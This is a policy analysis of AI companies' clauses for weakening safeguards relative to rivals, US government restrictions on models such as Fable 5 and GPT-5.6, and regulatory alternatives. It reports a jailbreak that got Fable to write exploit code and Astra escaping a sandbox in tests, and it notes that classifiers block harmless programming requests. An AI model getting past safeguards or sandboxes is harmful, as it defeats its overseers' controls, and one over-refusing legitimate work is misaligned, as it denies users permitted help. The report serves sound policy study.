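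Google DeepMind's treatment of a rival's model would depend on what "capabilities" means in its policy. At $10 an attempt, the restricted model and the rival's differ greatly in what they can do, but with unlimited money they may be equally capable. Microsoft and Amazon consider how much a model adds to what people already have, and a 100-fold reduction in cost is a substantial addition. Amazon's only example of an existing tool is internet search, so it may not compare its models with rivals' at all.

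OpenAI and Anthropic both consider cost in other parts of their policies. OpenAI tracks a danger only if attackers without frontier AI couldn't already cause it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Anthropic considers AI able to replace its researchers only if the AI's cost is within a factor of five of theirs. By that standard, a model that needs 100 times the compute would not count as a replacement. A company could assess rivals' models in the same way by setting a budget for each type of attacker and comparing the models at that budget.

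### The case for the clauses

If only one company restricts access to its model, it may lose a lot of business without protecting anyone, because honest customers and attackers can switch to a rival equally easily. Google DeepMind argues that certain protections help society only if all the relevant companies provide them.

Safeguards can also use a lot of compute and get in the way of honest users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the work being monitored. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards on Astra might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

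Anthropic adds that a careful developer who stops alone could leave the world less safe. Developers with the weakest protections would then determine the pace of development, and the one who stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a much better argument against pausing development than against keeping filters on a finished model. Fable's classifiers intervened in under 5 per cent of sessions, and a company can accept that level of interruption and still compete.

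The claim that weaker safeguards would add no misuse also depends on GovAI's three conditions about attackers, which often don't hold for novices and criminal groups. The claim is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous health advice, more people will be harmed when a second company drops its protections, because each company has its own users.

### Checking a rival and losing standards

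To use such a clause honestly, a company has to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't yet determined whether its own model had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. Companies know even less about other developers' models. Public reports may be based on different tests or exaggerate a model's performance, and developers keep some safeguards secret.

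Open-weight models are easier to check than closed models because anyone can download them, test them with a large budget and find out how easily their refusals can be removed. A closed model's safeguards interfere with testing, so an outsider may not learn what the model can do without them. Companies can solve this by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, but only if the rival agrees.

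A company can also choose test budgets that favor the answer it wants. If it tests its own model with 2 million tokens and a rival's with 50 million, the rival's model will look more dangerous relative to its own than it really is. A company that wanted to weaken its safeguards would have more reason to look for dangerous abilities in a rival's model than in its own. OpenAI's promise to share evidence would help if that evidence included the test budgets and scaffolds.

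Even if comparisons were accurate, the least careful company could still set the standard for everyone else. If it drops a safeguard, its competitors can cite this when they drop theirs. OpenAI's rule that it must stay more protective than the rival prevents the two companies from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because the rival can't cite OpenAI as a reason to go lower. But the rule sets no minimum, so the rival's safeguards still determine how far OpenAI may lower its own.

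Small changes can also add up. If ten successive adjustments each raise the total risk by 5 per cent, each company may reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 63 per cent, and nobody is responsible for tracking the total. A company could reduce this problem by measuring every adjustment against the same starting year instead of against its rivals' current practice. OpenAI does something similar when it decides which dangers to track, giving the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline.

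Williams and colleagues compare these clauses to an aviation company asking a regulator for weaker safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison fits accidents better than misuse, because a second unsafe airline kills additional passengers, while an attacker who has one adequate model may gain nothing from another. But their concern about slow erosion doesn't depend on the comparison and applies to misuse too.

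### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI first had to apply its highest threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, and it explained why in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model to the public two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

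The decision relied on benchmark scores and on tests in which experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. In the browser attack, it escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Astra made attacks more likely to succeed and also cheaper, since it used far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to exploit recent browser flaws.

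Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August. Other work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI followed its own rule only if that stricter security counts as the safeguards the framework required. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting it when Astra reached that level.

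The rating led to stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to offer them later through Daybreak Blue, part of its vetted-access programme. A model with the highest danger rating can therefore still be sold to the public with only some of its uses restricted.

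*Path to Astra* does not cite rival models as a reason for weaker safeguards. It reports that OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since it released its first High model in February. But the clause on rivals would have been hard to invoke for Astra, because OpenAI had no obvious competitor with Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic had restricted Mythos, and the strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was far behind Astra at building exploits. The clause will be easier to invoke when an open-weight model reaches the Critical level.

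### Whether other companies follow a restriction

Even if a restriction protects few people at first, it may lead other companies to adopt one. Anthropic's policy lists setting an example among the ways the company hopes to raise industry standards. If this works, a company that considers only its restriction's immediate effect will underestimate the restriction's value.

The vetted-access programmes that followed Mythos Preview offer some support. OpenAI announced its restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber within two weeks of Mythos Preview, and has since restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is also adding a group for approved defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI now gives much the same reason for early access as Anthropic did in April. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI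 can give defenders an advantage before attackers catch up.

However, OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic. OpenAI's framework had included trust-based access as a possible safeguard since April 2025, and Anthropic had described plans for tiered access in October 2024. A company is also unlikely to prepare a new model and a vetting programme in under two weeks. Both companies had reached similar capabilities at about the same time and may have responded independently to the same danger.

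OpenAI didn't follow the strictest part of Anthropic's example. It put GPT-5.5, a close rival of Mythos Preview, on public sale in April, and by June Anthropic had released Fable to the public too. The two companies seem to have settled on a weaker norm than the one Anthropic started with, in which they release the capable model to everyone but limit who can use it for advanced hacking.

This norm has had less effect on the developers of the most important substitutes. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with safeguards that didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Agreement among American companies therefore protects against misuse only while their models stay ahead.

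Companies copy one another's policies. OpenAI's framework notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy helped shape OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track. Permission to weaken safeguards may have spread the same way. Within about six months of Anthropic's broader clause, five other large companies had published policies that allowed for some comparison with rivals. Anthropic has since removed its clause, and the other companies' responses will show whether they are as ready to copy a stricter rule.

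Voluntary rules can also affect companies that would never have copied them, because those companies must obey any law based on the rules where it applies. GovAI notes that company safety policies provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

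## Government restrictions on single models and the alternatives to them

A government can restrict a model even if the developer's policy would allow its release. The US government did this twice in June 2026, first with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each time, other capable models remained commercially available.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June, three days after the company released the two models. It barred Anthropic from giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

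The order came from the Commerce Department, which gave no details of its security concern. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce told Anthropic that it now needed an export licence for the two models. Commerce relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, and on a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. But the ban covered foreigners of every nationality, and Commerce didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

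A jailbreak seems to have prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether eight models that the order didn't cover could write the same exploit demonstration, and all of them could, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

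Anthropic's results suggest the reported jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. The results are weaker evidence about Fable itself, because Anthropic started from flaws Fable had already found and didn't report token budgets or numbers of attempts. Fable also shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's claim at launch that Fable's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Someone with a much broader jailbreak could therefore have gained abilities that Opus 4.8 lacked. The government may have feared this, but it didn't give that reason in its letter.

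Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable went back on sale the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", roughly the danger that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and CyberScoop expects this to make Fable even harder to use for defensive security work.

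### Which attackers the withdrawal could have stopped

Neither Anthropic's account nor Lutnick's announcement contains evidence that the withdrawal prevented an attack. On the day of the order, Anthropic wrote that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm. The company later found no cyberattacks that used either model up to August, but the original safeguards could explain that as well as the withdrawal could.

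Attackers without a jailbreak lost almost nothing during the 19 days that Fable was offline, because Opus 4.8, which answered the hacking requests that Fable's classifiers flagged, stayed available. The order could therefore hinder only people who had already got past the classifiers or would have done so in that time.

Nineteen days is also a short head start for defenders. If they know of 100 flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every three months, they fix about 13 in 19 days. If fixing half takes them 20 months, as Anthropic's open-source figures suggest, they fix about two. Anthropic's vetted partners also lost access to Mythos 5, and only some American organisations got it back before July. The partners presumably still had the older Mythos Preview, which the order didn't cover.

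The stronger classifier was probably the most lasting result. Anthropic could have added it without taking Fable offline, although the order may have made the company act faster.

### GPT-5.6 and informal licensing

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of hacking ability.

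The order rules out mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order still lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, because the tests could measure when a model has become dangerous.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the government built this framework. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, having told the government which partners would take part. The company had been prepared to stagger the release, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that it hadn't expected a limit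 of around 20 partners, with the government approving each one.

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. GPT-5.5 was on public sale throughout, so the restriction denied attackers only the newer model's improvements, for about two weeks.

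Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now has a de facto licensing system. He reasons that no developer could treat a government request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. Conner accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but he objects to the secrecy and the lack of congressional authority. He also distrusts an administration that was already in a legal fight with Anthropic.

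The administration reportedly finalised its framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Transformer had already complained, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, that the June withdrawal was made without formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger.

Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether officials compare a model with the ones already available. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for jailbreak severity that would include this comparison. Under its first criterion, capability gain, a jailbreak would score low if weaker public models can do the same thing. According to Anthropic, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on this criterion. The other criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps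 with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the technique.

Export law may also be the wrong legal basis for restricting access. Harvard Law Review doubts that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting a model, because the user never receives its parameters. The export rules also treat a finished program differently from its source code, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct the source code from the program. That distinction weakens an argument the government could make, that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on similar grounds.

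Even with a sound legal basis, the US government could not restrict the most important substitutes. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and an American licence requirement would do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own model. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

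### Whether rules on single models are losing force

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind and the rest at GovAI, argue in *Position* that rules aimed at single models will work less well as more capability comes from what people add to a model after training. They call these additions "non-model gains" and describe three main kinds. Inference gains come from extra compute while the model runs, and systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and training for a narrow purpose. Asset gains come from special data, expertise or equipment that the developer's testers didn't have.

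A government could produce an asset gain by giving a model its secret list of software flaws or its classified weapons research. The gain could be large. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data improved performance as much as 1,000 times more training compute would have. But few organisations hold such assets, so asset gains matter more for states than for ordinary criminals.

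All three kinds of gain cause the same problem for regulators. A developer chooses safeguards based on tests it runs before release, and those results are out of date if users can then make the model much more capable. Only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, but many people can build or copy a scaffold.

The main objection is that the base model still limits what these additions can achieve. Google's Big Sleep, the first AI agent to discover a previously unknown flaw, combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, but the model was at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can do dangerous things, even if the best results still require the best model. They want other rules in addition to those on models.

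The reply is convincing for neglected networks that a cheap model with a good scaffold can already break into, but less so for well-defended targets such as the browser software in ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 completed no exploits.

New base models are also a major reason that widely available AI keeps improving, as GLM-5.3's rapid gains over GLM-5.2 and XBOW's tests of different models in its own agents suggest. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that extra inference did little for earlier models, and that complex scaffolds can help strong models more than weak ones. Rules on models could therefore stay effective longer if they covered the strongest open-weight models as well as the best closed ones.

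A better argument for their position is that developers can't find a model's limits before release, even if the base model sets those limits. AISI's cyber tests showed that tests with too small a token budget can miss what a model can do. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an attacker with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. Testers can answer this more easily than they can find the most the model could ever do.

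### Checks on cloud customers

If attackers rent the compute they need, regulators could require cloud companies to look for them. Goemans and colleagues discuss three ways to do this. Companies could verify their customers' identities. They could use automated filters to look for signs of misuse, keeping records only when the signs are strong. Or they could look for unusual patterns of inference use without inspecting what customers are doing.

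The researchers admit that unusual use may be hard to recognise. Renting a single eight-chip server for a day costs more than three times what it typically cost to take over AISI's hardest network with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a search for large bills would mostly find ordinary companies.

Combining several signals works better than relying on one. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 100 are attackers. A filter that catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. If the company investigates only the customers that a second, independent filter of equal accuracy also flags, it would investigate 81 attackers and about 100 innocent customers.

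In practice, the signals wouldn't be independent, because a legitimate security company both searches for vulnerabilities and uses a lot of compute. Goemans and colleagues would therefore exempt verified customers whose activity fits their stated purpose. They also acknowledge serious legal and commercial obstacles. Critics have called identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. When customers rent hardware to run their own model, the cloud company may need new techniques to check for misuse without exposing confidential data.

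Cloud checks miss anyone who owns the hardware, from a state with its own data centre to a novice running a small model on a gaming card. Ord adds that inference, unlike training, doesn't need one enormous site, so attackers can spread the work across many smaller providers. He expects this to weaken customer checks, data-centre monitoring and controls on chip exports. Attackers could also rent computing power from a provider in a country without such rules, or steal a legitimate customer's key, in which case an identity check would identify the customer instead of the attacker. The checks would mainly hinder people who need a very large model but can't afford a machine to run it.

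### Duties on scaffold builders and companies

Regulators could also make the companies that build powerful scaffolds responsible for them. They would compare what the finished system can do with what the model can do alone. If the scaffold adds a lot of capability, its builder would have to test the system and add safeguards, as model developers do. Goemans and colleagues would apply this only to the few systems that make a model significantly more capable, especially in programming, AI research and cybersecurity. They note that product liability and other laws often already give such companies some responsibility.

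Regulators could easily find AISLE and XBOW, which sell their systems openly. They would have more trouble with scaffolds that anyone can copy, such as AISLE's nano-analyzer. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 built its own scaffold and would have been very unlikely to register it. Rules for scaffold builders would therefore make commercial products harder to misuse, but most of the burden would fall on companies that sell to defenders.

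Company-level rules apply to the whole organisation that develops or sells AI. Regulators would check who can stop a release, how employees report problems, and whether the company reviews a model again before letting it reason for longer or giving it a new scaffold. Stricter rules would require companies to register or obtain a licence. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that already require some transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

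Such rules can cover models that a company uses but doesn't sell. Ord warns that companies could greatly improve their internal models without outsiders knowing, because the EU's rules require oversight only when a model goes on the European market. But Goemans and colleagues point out that companies may treat the rules as paperwork, that licences can protect established firms from competition, and that the approach works poorly for open-weight models and decentralised projects.

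### Monitoring after release and stronger defences

Governments could also require developers to keep testing their models after release. Developers would watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new scaffolds, retest their models with those scaffolds and share information about attacks. The developer of a closed model can respond by changing its safeguards for every user, as Anthropic did with Fable less than three weeks after Amazon's report, but the developer of an open-weight model can do little more than warn people. If a scaffold's builder keeps it private, developers may learn about it only after an attack.

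Goemans and colleagues consider inference gains easier to forecast than systems gains, because performance follows measurable trends as compute increases. Regulators could therefore ask developers for a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score. The curve would show whether a model was still improving when the test ended. Developers could not produce a similar curve for scaffolds that don't exist yet.

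Stronger public defences work whichever model an attacker uses. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a clearinghouse, led by the US Treasury under the June executive order, through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find flaws in widely used software and coordinate the release of patches. The Council warns that finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders, and Glasswing's slow progress on open-source software supports this. The clearinghouse also won't help an operator that lacks the staff to install the patches.

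In biology, defenders can control physical materials. Goemans and colleagues cite a US plan that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers with robust screening. If all suppliers screened their customers, attackers would face the same obstacle whether they used a public or a restricted model. But a single supplier that doesn't screen could let attackers avoid that obstacle. Leicht argues that stronger defences would also reduce the pressure to restrict AI.

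### Why training-compute thresholds miss inference

Some laws identify potentially dangerous models by how much compute the developer used to train them. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law uses 10²⁶ FLOP together with a company's revenue. President Biden's executive order also used 10²⁶ FLOP, without a revenue test, until Trump revoked it.

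These thresholds don't count the compute people use to run a model after its release. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below all the thresholds. With 10,000 times as much inference compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above all of them.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Ord cites estimates that using 10 times as much inference compute improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much training compute. A 10,000-fold increase in inference compute is four tenfold increases, so it would improve performance as much as using 81 (3⁴) to 10,000 (10⁴) times as much training compute. At the low end, the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The gains also often stop after a few tenfold increases. With 10,000 times the inference compute,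 a task that normally costs $1 would cost $10,000.

Training compute is still a useful first filter, because the most capable models usually require a lot of it and also benefit from extra inference. Regulators could add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. But Ord notes that this would complicate the rules and make the dividing line less clear.

The other option is to test what models can do when given a large inference budget. Ord explains that the EU could do this under its existing law, while California would have to change its own. The EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account. The classified tests under Trump's June order also measure ability directly.

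### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which would give the administration's informal licensing a legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

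Evaluations could catch capability that comes from inference, which a training-compute threshold would miss. Whether they did would depend especially on how many tokens and which scaffolds the evaluators used. Evaluators inside companies would be well placed to repeat the tests as scaffolds improve and to examine models before the public knows about them.

The power to block a model would do less to limit the use of substitutes. If a regulator approved a closed model in January and somebody published a much better scaffold for it in June, the regulator would have to reopen its decision. But blocking the closed model would not stop people from using the same scaffold with a compatible open-weight model they had already downloaded.
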